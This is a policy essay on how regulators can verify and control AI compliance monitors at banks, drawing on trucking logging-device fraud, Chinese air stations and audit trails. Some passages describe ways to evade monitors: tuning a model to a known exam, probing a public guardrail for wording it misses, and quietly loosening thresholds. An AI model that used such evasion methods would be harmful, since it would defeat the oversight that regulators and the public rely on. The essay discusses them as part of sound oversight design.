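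These attacks take skill and other people would know about them, so a bank seems unlikely to use them to save on reviewers. U.S. Bank and TD simply chose lenient settings. It would be more worrying if regulators came to treat a hardware signature as conclusive, because a few forgeries could then go unquestioned for years.

### Proof without trusted hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker. The bank first publishes a commitment to the monitor, a fingerprint that ties the bank to one model without revealing it. For each verdict, the bank produces a proof that this model gave this output for this input. The proof system turns the computation into a very large set of equations, and the proof shows that the bank knows numbers that satisfy all of them, without revealing the numbers. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure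 for Verifiable AI*).

Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it, because the proof has to account for every intermediate result inside the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests in which an established system took 388 seconds to prove one pass through a model with seven billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. If the invented bank needed one pass per message, producing the proofs would keep about 150 graphics processors busy all month.

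The bank could instead prove only a sample of its verdicts. It would send the regulator the Merkle root of the month's verdicts, the regulator would pick 1,000 of them at random, and the bank would prove those, which would take one processor four and a half days. Because the bank has to commit to its verdicts before it knows which ones the regulator will choose, it can't prepare honest answers for the sample alone. If it had falsified 1% of the verdicts, the sample would almost certainly include some of them. If it had falsified only 100 of the million, the chance of the sample including any would be about one in ten, so the regulator should also pick messages it already has reason to suspect.

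The computation needed for these proofs is falling quickly. Xia and colleagues list a company's system that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one graphics processor. At that speed, a bank might be able to prove every verdict, though they warn that such figures come from different hardware and security levels and aren't directly comparable. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes another shortcut, a proof that takes 12 milliseconds to check but rests on weaker assumptions than standard cryptography.

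The provers that Xia and colleagues measured also first convert the model to simpler arithmetic. The proof therefore covers a slightly altered copy of the monitor, which the bank would also have to use for its daily screening. For now, secure hardware is probably the practical choice for checking every message, while zero-knowledge proofs suit disputes over single verdicts where neither side will trust the other's machine.

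### What a valid proof leaves open

Both kinds of proof can establish that this monitor, with these settings, gave this verdict on this input. With such proof, a vendor could no longer loosen its model between inspections without changing the measurement, and a bank couldn't show examiners a strict configuration and use a different one for the rest of the year.

Neither kind of proof shows that the monitor's settings were adequate. If U.S. Bank had run its program in an enclave, the hardware would have correctly signed every monthly batch of alerts, even though the bank's cap suppressed the rest. TD could have had valid proofs for the 8% of its transactions that reached the monitor while the other 92% went unmonitored. Jin and colleagues stress that their system does not prove safety, and their own tests show why, since one of the guardrails they ran recognised only 54% of the unsafe messages.

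Publishing the monitor's code can make this worse. Outsiders can match a measurement to a program only if somebody publishes or inspects the code. But Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer can study a public guardrail until it finds wording the guardrail misses. Salespeople with a copy of the bank's monitor could do the same. A regulator could reduce the risk by having a trusted reviewer inspect the code in private and publish only the approved measurement.

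The word "attestation" adds to the confusion because it means something different in accounting. A SOC 2 report, the kind at issue in the Delve affair, is an accountant's attestation. A professional chooses what to test, weighs the evidence against suitable criteria, and signs an opinion for which a licensing body can hold that person responsible. Remote attestation confirms only which program ran, using a signature from the hardware. The signature would be just as valid for a monitor that passed every message. The two can support each other, since an accountant who has verified the signed log no longer has to rely on the vendor's screenshots, but a firm that advertises an "attested" monitor should have to explain which kind it means.

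### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, companies that supply these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on firms that use the systems. Financial institutions keep the logs with the other documents that financial law requires.

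These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and the management of workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. A bank that buys its monitor in 2027 could remain exempt for years, although replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change.

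Many compliance monitors may fall outside these articles. Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, which could include a monitor that reads staff messages but probably not one that looks for money laundering in customers' payments.

The Act also largely leaves open what the log must contain. It specifies entries only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. It doesn't require a hash chain or a copy outside the firm, and Zhao notes that it doesn't settle which records would prove a given claim. Technical standards may fill some of the gap. As of September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

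American brokerage firms have had stricter storage rules for much longer. Rule 17a-4 used to require them to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that, since 2023, a firm may instead use an ordinary system if it keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, including who made it, so that the firm can re-create the original record.

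The same amendments weakened the outsider's role. Previously, a third party had to have access to the records and promise regulators that it would hand them over. Now one of the firm's own executives can make that promise instead. The trail stays in the firm's system, and the SEC's guide mentions no duty to give anyone else a hash of it. According to CertFuel's *Electronic Recordkeeping and Where Records Must Live*, a study guide for securities exams, the system must automatically verify that its storage is complete and accurate. That check covers only the records that reach the system.

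Brokerage firms must keep their business communications under the rule, so examiners can usually obtain the messages a monitor checked. The rule was not written with AI monitors in mind and doesn't plainly cover the score of a message that the monitor passed or the instructions it was using that day. An examiner could run today's monitor on messages from three years ago and still not know how the firm's monitor scored them at the time.

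## Certifying monitors and licensing their vendors

Certification means that a regulator, or a body it has accredited, approves a monitor after testing it against a published standard. An examiner could more easily reconstruct what a monitor did three years ago if someone had tested it before the firm bought it. Approval can go wrong, as in American trucking, where the regulator has kept a list of approved compliance devices since 2017 without testing them first.

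### A list of untested devices

A US truck driver may generally drive for at most 11 hours after 10 hours off duty. Most drivers who cross state lines must log their hours with an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the engine and records when the truck moves. The trucking firm buys the device and can change vendors. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) publishes the list of devices that firms may use.

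Vendors of electronic logging devices (ELDs) certify their own products. Lockridge (2025), in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*, quotes the trucking consultant Brandon Wiseman as saying that FMCSA historically listed the devices without testing them, validating their software or inspecting their hardware.

Some vendors apparently sold a way around the rule. Drivers at Extra Mile International, a fleet of 200 trucks, swore that an editing service routinely gave them extra hours on demand, according to CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026). FMCSA alleges that other vendors let firms call a support line to erase driving time while the truck was on the road, or uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour. A 650-mile trip takes ten hours at 65 miles an hour, so a log that records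 it as five hours implies a speed of 130. Anyone who compared the distance with the time could have spotted this without knowing how the software worked.

Most tampering is harder to see. Jeremy Disbrow of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which represents roadside inspectors, told the trade press that tampered logs "usually look perfect" and that vendors often alter the shipping papers to match.

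Trucking firms can also cheat without a dishonest vendor. After a truck and a bus crashed in 2022, federal investigators found that the truck's owner, Triton Logistics, had created accounts for drivers who did not exist. The truck's driver told them that the company's instructions for running out of legal hours were to stop, call the office so that staff could log in an invented colleague, and then carry on driving. The device correctly recorded the login it received, so a laboratory test would probably have found nothing wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that vendors keep a log of every driver login and account change, including when it was made and by whom.

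### Revoked devices that came back

When FMCSA finds a device deficient, it removes it from the list. Trucking firms then have 60 days to replace the device and must keep their logs on paper or in other software in the meantime. After that, inspectors take drivers off the road if they still use it. But FMCSA (2025) promises to relist a device once its vendor has corrected the deficiencies. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Are You Using One of These Revoked ELDs?* (2026) reported that in January 2026 two of eight recently revoked devices were soon back on the list. Relisting is fair to a vendor with a technical fault, but it is a weak response to one that sells false logs, because that vendor can fix the fault FMCSA found and keep selling them.

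A vendor can also return under another name. Zach Meiborg, who owns a trucking company, says vendors copy their code and start a new company the following week. FMCSA said self-certification had encouraged vendors to register revoked devices again, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. Dragon ELD and Action ELD, which FMCSA revoked in May 2026, shared an address and ownership with the device that court documents link to the alleged cheating at Extra Mile. In July it revoked a device from a provider whose previous device had let a driver work for 47 hours before a deadly crash, according to Overdrive's *ELD registry cleanup*. FMCSA did not publish the specific faults it had found.

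Many listed devices may not be separate products. Wilkens (2026), in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, reports that dozens may run on the same software platforms, so a fault can persist after any one device is removed. Ohr, in *White-labeled and vulnerable*, makes a similar complaint about white-labelled devices, which one company makes and others sell under their own brands.

In December 2025 FMCSA announced what it called a complete overhaul of its vetting. Staff now check a vendor's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with the lists of active, inactive, revoked and pending devices. They then approve the application, ask for more information, review it further or deny it. Vendors still certify their own devices, and FMCSA doesn't test them.

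The comparison with revoked devices is probably the most useful part, since it would have flagged the address shared by Dragon, Action and the Extra Mile device. But a more careful vendor would use a different address and new pictures. FMCSA gave no timetable for the new process. *trucknews.com* asked whether it would cover devices already on the list, but the agency had not answered when *FMCSA outlines new plan to stop ELD cheating* was published.

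### Counting the removals

On 12 November 2026 FMCSA made its largest removal so far of electronic logging devices from its registered list. It revoked 121 devices, and vendors voluntarily withdrew another 12 (Lockridge, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, 2026). FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) therefore counts only the revocations, while the title of the agency's press release gives the total of 133. The press release calls all 133 illegal, although a vendor might withdraw a device simply because it no longer sells it.

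Sources differ on how many devices FMCSA removed in 2025. In early December, Transport Topics counted 25 for the year so far, while FreightWaves' *Revoked ELDs up 62% so far in 2025* (2025) counted 34 from federal data, compared with 21 in 2024. The lower count probably leaves out a group of devices from one vendor, Gorilla Fleet Safety, that FMCSA removed in May. On 30 December FMCSA removed four more devices according to its press release that day, or five according to its *Removed ELDs December 30 2025* (2025). Adding these to the 34 gives a 2025 total of 38 or 39, and FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* uses 38.

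The agency removed far more in 2026. FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026) counted 27 revocations by 4 March. Adding 12 in May, 10 in July and the 121 in November gives at least 170, before subtracting devices that FMCSA later reinstated. The increase doesn't show that fraud grew, because FMCSA was also looking harder.

Gorilla Fleet Safety's case also suggests that a removal may change little. Ten months after the earlier removal, on 4 March 2026, FMCSA revoked 14 devices, ten of them from this vendor, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA decertifies 14 ELDs amid ongoing purge* (2026). The company said it was working with the agency to resolve the matter.

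Mass removals can also hit vendors that FMCSA soon readmits. FleetOwner's *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list* (2026) reported that Forza ELD was back on the list on 18 November, six days after the mass removal. Trucking firms that had followed FMCSA's advice and switched at once would have paid for a new device they didn't need.

### Independent testing

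The American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents the firms that buy the devices, wants independent certification. Its plan, released four days after the November purge, makes six recommendations, and ATA believes FMCSA could carry out three of them fairly quickly without new rules (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*). The roadside inspectors' alliance has also called for third-party certification. In an analysis that ATA cites, the alliance found a 56% higher rate of reportable crashes at fleets with tampering violations. Some of that difference may come from other bad habits at firms that cheat.

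Firms that obey the limits on drivers' hours have reason to ask for stricter approval of the devices they buy. They lose business to rivals whose drivers work longer, so they gain from a device that nobody can adjust. FMCSA's administrator said in October 2026 that changes to device certification were in the works (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA's Barrs*).

ATA's model is Canada, where an accredited testing body must approve a vendor's device before truckers may use it. Transport Canada's *List of electronic logging devices* has 106 entries, each with a certificate number and a date. Some devices appear more than once. Azuga's HOS001, for instance, has one certificate from April 2022 and another from June 2024, which suggests that each certificate covers a particular version of a device.

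Independent testing leaves two problems. A vendor in Canada applies to one of several accredited testing bodies, so a body that wants more work has the same reason as a Gujarat auditor to be lenient. The danger is probably smaller, because the body tests a machine against a technical standard and others can repeat the test. The other is the one at Triton, where a trucking firm misused a working device. A certificate can't prevent that, though a standard could require the login record that the safety board wanted.

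### Trucks and banks

The market for truckers' devices is a warning about AI monitors because it works in the same way. In both markets, a firm buys the software that checks it, and a vendor can attract customers by making the check easier to evade. The regulator mostly sees what the software reports. Approval helps to sell the product even if nobody has tested it.

But truckers' devices record facts, such as when the wheels turned, whereas a monitor often has to judge whether a sentence amounts to a promise. Fuel receipts, toll records and a truck's position can show that a log is false. At the invented bank, no outside record shows that the monitor should have flagged "you can count on 6%". An AI monitor therefore needs a harder test than a logging device, and its vendor will find it easier to dispute the result.

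Approval is also more attractive for monitors than for logs because a tester can usually reproduce a monitor's failure to catch breaches by sending it a message and reading the verdict. Dishonest log vendors altered records after the event, which a test before sale rarely reveals.

### What a certificate has to fix

A certificate that names only a vendor's product leaves the bank free to change almost everything that decides what the product finds.

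| What the certificate should fix | What could happen at the invented bank otherwise |
|---|---|
| Version | The vendor passes with release 4.2 and ships a more lenient 4.3 |
| Settings | The vendor passes with a threshold of 0.7 and the bank runs the monitor at 0.9 |
| Data feed | The monitor passes every test but never receives one chat app |
| Updates | A new underlying model scores the same messages lower |
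| Test cases | The vendor trains its monitor on last year's exam |
| Vendor's identity | Software that failed returns under a new name |

The monitor's version is the easiest thing to specify. The certificate can include a hash of the program, and remote attestation can confirm that the bank is running that version.

For thresholds, exemptions and alert limits, the certificate could state the loosest values a bank may use, and the tester should run the exam at those values. The bank could then set stricter values whenever it liked. Written instructions have no loosest value. A bank might add a sentence that looks harmless, such as "ignore routine market commentary", and cause the monitor to miss half the forecasts of returns. The tester would therefore have to rerun the exam with each bank's final instructions. This takes little work, because software reads the cases and people only need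 to write and mark new ones.

A product certificate cannot cover the data feed, because the feed exists only at the bank. Each installation needs a separate approval, in which someone compares the monitor's message count with counts from the mail and chat providers. Regulators who skip this step will end up certifying monitors like the one TD Bank used, which did not check 92% of the bank's transactions.

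Updates complicate certification because vendors may change the underlying model several times a year. Requiring a full exam before every release would delay security fixes. One compromise would let an urgent update run for 30 days before the retest, provided that the vendor keeps the last approved version ready so banks can go back to it if the update fails. Banks couldn't switch to manual review the way truckers return to manual records when FMCSA revokes a device. Reading a million messages at one minute each takes about 16,700 hours, the monthly work of about 100 people.

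### Keeping the exam secret

Vendors can tune software to a test they know. From 2015, American regulators exposed Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while being tested. A monitor's vendor could train it on examples resembling the test cases, honestly believing that this improved it, and the score would rise much more than the monitor's performance on other messages.

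The tester therefore has to keep the cases secret and replace some of them each time. Secrecy is difficult because many monitors run on the vendor's own computers, so every test message passes through them. The tester could mix the cases into a bank's ordinary traffic or run the monitor in a sealed enclave. Afterwards the tester should tell the vendor what kind of breach its monitor missed, such as forecasts of returns, but not the wording of the messages.

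Vendors can fairly complain that the examiners behind a secret exam can be wrong. If the experts who wrote the cases marked a lawful message as a breach, a good monitor loses points and its vendor can't see why. A panel could review disputed cases, show them to the vendor and then retire them. The exam would lose a few cases each year but stay credible with vendors.

Retakes also need a limit. Suppose the standard requires a monitor to catch 80% of breaches, and the exam contains 400 breaches. A monitor with a true catch rate of 78% has about an 18% chance of catching the 320 it needs to pass. With five attempts on fresh cases, its chance of passing at least once is about 64%. A vendor could get around a limit on retakes by submitting the same software under five brands, as the makers of logging devices seem able to do.

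This is the main reason to license vendors as well as certify monitors. A licence can require a company to name its owners, its earlier products and anyone else who sells its software, and it can bar people who ran a company that lost its licence for fraud. The tester can check some of this independently. If two supposedly different monitors give identical scores to hundreds of difficult messages, they almost certainly run the same software. Shared wrong verdicts would be weaker evidence, because language models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

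It is less clear whether regulators should publish the scores. Scores would help banks find the best monitor, but they would also help banks find the most lenient one with a certificate. Publishing only whether a monitor passed would hide that information, but it would also remove vendors' reward for doing much better than the minimum. Banks can already look for lenient monitors by comparing alert counts in trials, so the case for publishing seems slightly stronger.

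### A presumption for firms that use approved tools

O'Keefe and Frazier would give legal weight to official approval of compliance software. Under one of their proposals, which they call an automatability trigger, a law would take effect only after an official finds that a tool can do the compliance work accurately and cheaply.

O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a bill that fines anyone who exports certain AI models without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that make it much easier for a person without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. The bill takes effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system can tell whether a model is covered. The system must wrongly include no more than 1% of models and wrongly omit no more than 1%. It must also be available to every affected firm on fair terms, cost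 at most $10,000 per evaluation, and produce a summary that people can review. The figures are placeholders for the drafters of a real law to set. O'Keefe and Frazier admit that a law with such a trigger could take effect too late if dangerous models appear before the tools do.

Their other proposal would reward firms that adopt approved tools. A regulator might inspect these firms less often. In an enforcement case, they might receive a rebuttable presumption of compliance, which means the regulator would have to prove that the firm broke the law. The strongest version would treat proper use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care and block negligence suits altogether.

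The trigger suggests what standard a tool might have to meet, but the 1% limit doesn't transfer easily to other monitors. Few companies train models that cost more than $10 million, so a tool that wrongly includes 1% of them causes little trouble. At the invented bank, 999,000 of the million monthly messages are lawful, and a monitor that flags 1% of those produces 9,990 false alerts. If it also misses 1% of the 1,000 breaches, it catches 990, so only one alert in 11 is real. A monitor that met the limits would still leave reviewers a lot of work, and the bank would look for ways to reduce it.

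Proving such a low error rate also requires a large test. A monitor has to catch all of about 300 planted breaches before a tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%, and if it misses one, the test needs more than 470. The result applies only to breaches like the planted ones.

Suppose the invented bank buys a monitor that meets the standard and connects everything except one chat app, which carries 60,000 messages a month. Salespeople prefer the app for delicate conversations, so it holds 400 of the bank's 1,000 breaches. The monitor misses six of the 600 breaches it receives, or 1%. The bank misses 406 of the 1,000, or about 41%, even though the monitor's certificate is genuine.

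O'Keefe and Frazier's exception for firms that mislead or manipulate their tool would apply here. It also covers incomplete information, apparently even if nobody left the app out on purpose. That is sensible, because a bank can nearly always say that an app was still waiting for a technical connection.

If the presumption holds until the regulator shows that the feed was incomplete, the regulator has to find an omission that only the bank's records would reveal, and the presumption may have reduced the inspections that could find it. Even under ordinary supervision, U.S. Bank hid its alert limits from its regulator for years. A conclusive presumption would be worse still for a cheated customer, who could not sue without proving that the bank had used the tool improperly.

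The remedy is to make the firm prove completeness before it gets any protection. The bank would produce the approved settings, its record of changes, and message counts from its mail and chat providers. The presumption would cover only messages that the monitor read under those settings, and only if reviewers dealt properly with the alerts. The bank would then have no presumption in its favor for messages in the missing app, but would keep its protection for the rest.

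With that condition, the presumption could improve the data feed. A bank ordinarily gains nothing by telling a regulator that its monitor can't read one of its chat apps. If connecting an app brings legal protection for the messages in it, the bank's lawyers have a reason to ask for the connection. The bank may still decide that it is safer to leave 60,000 awkward messages unread, but the regulator would know from the list which channels are unprotected.

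O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that regulators might adopt such a scheme only if several approved vendors compete, since a single vendor could charge what it liked. Competition keeps the price down, but it also lets firms look for the approved vendor that finds the fewest problems. Approval makes that search safer for the firm, since even the most lenient approved vendor is officially certified.

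### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023), by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to license private companies to do the regulating. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm, and license private regulators that show they can achieve them. Every firm in the industry would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would choose their own methods and compete for clients. The government would supervise them and revoke the licence of any that fell short.

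Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and public agencies lack the expertise to turn the public's wishes into technical rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies answerable to nobody. A licensed private regulator could pay for the engineers, and competition would reward it for finding cheaper ways to reach the government's target. It would probably do most of its daily checking with an AI monitor, so such monitors fit this scheme well.

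In certification, a body checks a monitor against a standard that officials have approved. In a regulatory market, licensees set the standard and officials examine the results. This approach would suit a technology that changes every few months, because officials wouldn't have to rewrite the standard each time.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, drew on similar ideas. In its original form, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary, and the incentive to seek it was some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled in a Senate committee that year. The Illinois audit law does not license auditors, so an auditor cannot lose a licence for poor work.

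### Whether firms would pick the most lenient licensee

One objection to licensed private regulators is that firms will hire the most lenient one. A licence alone does not prevent this. Chile's vehicle inspection stations became more lenient when they gained competitors, even though the government had selected the companies and limited their number.

Supporters of regulatory markets can reply that Chile's officials did not make the concessions depend on results. If a licence does depend on results, a lenient vendor risks its whole business and not just a fine, so leniency is profitable only at a lower chance of exposure. In the earlier example, strictness cost the vendor $400,000 on average in lost business, and leniency was profitable only if the chance of exposure was below 4%. If exposure would end a licence worth $50 million, that threshold falls to 0.8%.

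The reply is right about the incentive, but it assumes that the government can measure the result and will act on it. Measurement works when harms are frequent and visible, and when officials can trace them to a licensee's clients. A regulator could judge private inspectors of delivery robots by how often the robots injure people. But nobody knows how much laundered money passes through a bank, and a catastrophe caused by an AI model would come too late to be a useful measure. Fewer reports of a harm can also mean that a licensee has become worse at finding it, so a government that rewards low numbers may encourage underreporting.

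Officials could make up for the missing measurement by secretly sending test messages through the systems of every licensee's clients and judging each licensee by the share it caught. This would take some of the expertise that Hadfield and Clark think governments lack, but much less than writing the rules or running the monitors.

Withdrawing a licence may be harder than measuring failure. If three licensees serve all the large banks, removing one leaves a third of the industry without a legal monitor until the other two can take over. Officials would be tempted to accept an improvement plan instead. FMCSA could revoke 121 devices in a day because truckers had plenty of alternatives, but many vendors in that market also competed to help firms cheat. A regulator that licenses only a few companies needs milder penalties that don't disrupt existing clients, such as barring a lenient licensee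 from taking new clients for a year.

Licensed competition therefore seems reasonable for AI monitors only if the government runs its own secret tests and ties the licences to the results. Without the tests, licensing could be worse than leaving the market unregulated, since a bank with a lenient monitor could point to the government's approval when a customer complained.

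## Regulators that choose, pay for or run the monitor

A licence that depends on secret tests limits how lenient a vendor can be. But the bank still picks and pays the vendor, chooses the settings, connects the data and decides how many people review the alerts. A regulator could take over some or all of this control. Roughly in order of how much the firm gives up, it could take five measures:

1. assign the vendor;
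2. pay the vendor from a levy on the industry;
3. fix the monitor's settings;
4. rerun the monitor on a sample of the firm's raw data;
5. operate the monitor itself.

Most of the experience with such measures comes from human reviewers, stock-trading records and air sensors.

### Assigning the vendor

If the regulator assigned the invented bank a certified vendor, the bank could no longer try out three monitors and buy the one that raised the fewest alerts, or threaten to leave a strict vendor. It would still pay the vendor's invoices, and it could still loosen the settings, leave a chat app unmonitored or employ too few reviewers.

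The US Justice Department uses a weaker version with companies that settle criminal cases. Prosecutors can require such a company to accept an outside expert who checks its compliance programme and reports to them. Lawyers call this person a corporate monitor, a term unrelated to monitoring software. The head of the department's Criminal Division set out the current procedure in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025). The company proposes three to five candidates and says which it prefers. Prosecutors interview them all and can ask for more names, and the department has the final say. Candidates must certify that they have no ties to the company and did not work for it in the past two years. The company pays the corporate monitor and must promise not to employ them for at least two years afterwards.

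The department can reject a weak candidate, but it chooses from the company's list. A lawyer who wants regular monitoring work needs future companies to list them, so a reputation for being easy to deal with probably helps.

Galeotti's 2025 memo also tightened control of costs. Agreements must now cap the corporate monitor's hourly rate, the department must approve a budget before each phase of the work, and the company, the corporate monitor and the prosecutors must meet at least twice a year. Unlike the Gujarat auditors, an expert who bills by the hour for several years has a reason to find more problems, and these changes address that bias. *Building Trust From Day One* (2026), a guide by the law firm Winston Taylor, calls the "runaway monitor" a "most feared being". A vendor that charged an assigned bank for each alert would have the same incentive, so a flat fee is safer.

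In Britain the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, can order a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The FCA always sets the scope and the firm always pays, but either may appoint the reviewer. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, the firm appointed the reviewer in 26 of that year's 31 cases and the FCA in five. Twelve of the reviews concerned financial crime.

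The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each, but costs vary widely. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) lists three that together cost about £625,000, so the other 16 must have averaged about £2.9 million.

The FCA's figures cover the number, subjects and costs of reviews, but not how strict the reviewers were. Even with data on strictness, comparing the five reviewers the FCA appointed with the other 26 wouldn't show the effect of letting firms choose, because the FCA presumably makes the appointment itself when it trusts the firm least. If it decided at random in some cases who appoints the reviewer, it would learn within a few years how much the firm's choice affects strictness.

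### Paying the vendor from a levy

Under a levy, every bank would pay into a fund that pays the vendors. The charge should depend on the bank's size, because a charge per message would reward a bank for connecting fewer channels, and a charge per alert would reward it for having fewer alerts. A levy would remove the bank's control over the vendor's pay, but the bank could still choose the vendor unless the regulator assigned one. Either way, the bank would still control the settings, the data feed and the reviewers.

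In 2016, China's environment ministry transferred the country's air-quality stations from city governments, whose leaders' careers depended partly on the readings, to six private companies. It assigned each company a set of cities and paid the companies itself. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that many cities got round the reform by buying something else from their assigned company, typically monitoring services for areas outside the national network.

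Cities and companies that did any such business together had a 12.5% chance of signing a contract in a given quarter of 2015. After the reform, that chance rose about 17 percentage points more where the company also ran the city's stations than where it did not. Once a city had signed a contract with the company running its stations, the stations' readings fell, but satellite measurements of its air did not change. The extra contracts came from cities whose leaders were young enough to hope for promotion. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion in the cities that signed these contracts undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement. They infer the collusion from this pattern and did not observe any deals, but the gap between the station and satellite measurements is hard to explain otherwise.

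A regulator that wants an independent vendor has to prevent firms from choosing the vendor and from buying other things from it. Swedish car inspection stations could sell only inspections, but they became more lenient because drivers could choose among them. In China, station operators became more lenient because cities could buy other things from them, even though the cities could not choose their operator.

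A levy and assignment would remove the expected $400,000 cost of strictness in the earlier example, which came from putting a $2 million contract at risk. But if the vendor also hoped to sell the bank $3 million of other software, and strictness made that sale 20 percentage points less likely, it would lose an expected $600,000. The remedy is to bar the vendor from other business with the bank during the assignment and for some time afterwards, as the Justice Department does for corporate monitors. Fisman and colleagues suspect that China did not impose such a ban because it might have put companies off bidding. A ban could also deter monitoring vendors, since the largest sell banks many other products.

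A levy also causes disputes among those who pay it. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of orders and trades in US-listed shares and options, which regulators search for market abuse. The SEC approved it in 2016 and left the exchanges and FINRA to run it with the industry's money. Each exchange and FINRA has a vote on the operating committee, and critics say this gives groups that own several exchanges too much influence over the budget, according to the law firm Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. Brokers, who were to pay part of the cost, have no vote. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* reports that a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 funding order.

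While they argued, the annual cost rose from an estimated $55.8 million in 2016 to more than $248 million in the 2025 budget, according to SEC figures reported by PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal rules. Part of the rise was avoidable. In March 2026 the SEC let the operators keep data for less time and drop functions that regulators seldom used, which it expects to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with 2025, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). CAT LLC, the company that operates the database, budgets about $147 million in expenses for 2026 in its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026).

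### Fixing the settings

If the regulator fixed the monitor's settings, a bank could not quietly raise a threshold or exempt its best-paid sales team. The bank would still choose the vendor, control the data feed and review the alerts.

China's air stations show how much a rule on complete data can matter. Until China automated them, a city could report a daily average for coarse dust from 12 hours of readings and an annual average from 60 days, so it could leave out the dirtiest half of a day or most of a year. The minimums then rose to 20 hours and 324 days. An equivalent rule for a bank would set the minimum share of messages that the monitor must read on each channel.

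Thresholds and instructions are harder for a regulator to set, partly because a public threshold helps criminals stay below it. If the regulator instead wrote an instruction for each bank, it would need staff who know each bank's business. It would also have to keep up with salespeople, who can find new wording for a promise in a day, while American agencies usually take months to change a rule. A bank that followed official settings would have a good defence when those settings missed something. If the OCC had set U.S. Bank's limit of 500 alerts a month, the bank could have blamed the OCC for the missed transactions.

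### Rerunning the monitor on a 1% sample

A rerun lets the regulator check what the monitor did while leaving the bank in charge of it. Each month the regulator would draw 10,000 of the invented bank's 1,000,000 messages at random, run them through its own copy of the monitor and compare the verdicts with the bank's log. The regulator should collect the messages from the mail and chat providers, because a bank that supplied the sample could leave out the awkward ones. Before the bank learns which messages are in the sample, it should also have to send the regulator the hash of its log.

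Suppose the bank says it uses the strict threshold from the earlier example, which flags 20,000 messages a month and catches 900 of the 1,000 breaches, but it actually uses the lenient one, which flags 1,000 and catches 400. The table shows how well the sample would reveal this and other problems, taking each one separately.

| Problem at the bank | What the regulator would expect to find in 10,000 messages | Strength of the evidence |
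|---|---|---|
| It uses a more lenient threshold than it reported | Its own copy flags about 200 messages, the bank's log shows about 10 | Conclusive |
| It left out a chat app that carries 60,000 messages | About 600 messages with no entry in the log | Conclusive |
| It exempted a sales team that sends 5,000 messages | About 50 messages with no score | Very strong |
| It misses 500 breaches that the strict threshold would catch | About five more breaches, but anything from one to ten is likely | Weak |
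| It misses 100 breaches at either threshold | About one, and only if someone reads all 10,000 messages | Almost none |

The sample is good for checking whether the bank ran the monitor it described, because a false description affects many messages. It gives only a rough estimate of breaches, because only about ten of the 10,000 messages break a rule. Five missed breaches in the sample would suggest 500 missed in the month, but the true number could plausibly be 200 or 1,000.

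A bank can also pass with a lenient threshold if it reports that threshold and uses it, because a rerun at the reported settings will match the log almost perfectly. The regulator should therefore run the sample twice, once at the reported settings to check that the bank used them and once at a stricter standard to see what the bank's choice misses.

Running the sample once would cost about $6 on an ordinary graphics processor and $290 in the slow prototype enclave, at the prices used earlier for the bank's full million messages. Reading the 200 messages flagged at the strict threshold would take about 17 hours. For a better count of missed breaches, the regulator could run the earlier below-threshold test on a whole month of messages, on the bank's premises. It would expect to find 26 breaches instead of five.

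Independent measurement has worked well elsewhere. It exposed the false reports in Gujarat, and it exposed the collusion in China because cities could not influence the satellite readings. A regulator's copy of a bank's monitor is a less independent check than a satellite because it would misclassify the same messages as the bank's copy. The regulator can use it to catch a bank that misuses the monitor, but not to find a flaw in the monitor itself.

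### Running the monitor

A regulator could also receive the bank's messages directly, run the monitor and have its own staff review the alerts. The bank would no longer control the choice of vendor, the payment, the settings or the number of reviewers. It would still decide how to respond to a finding, and its staff could still move a conversation to a channel the regulator doesn't monitor.

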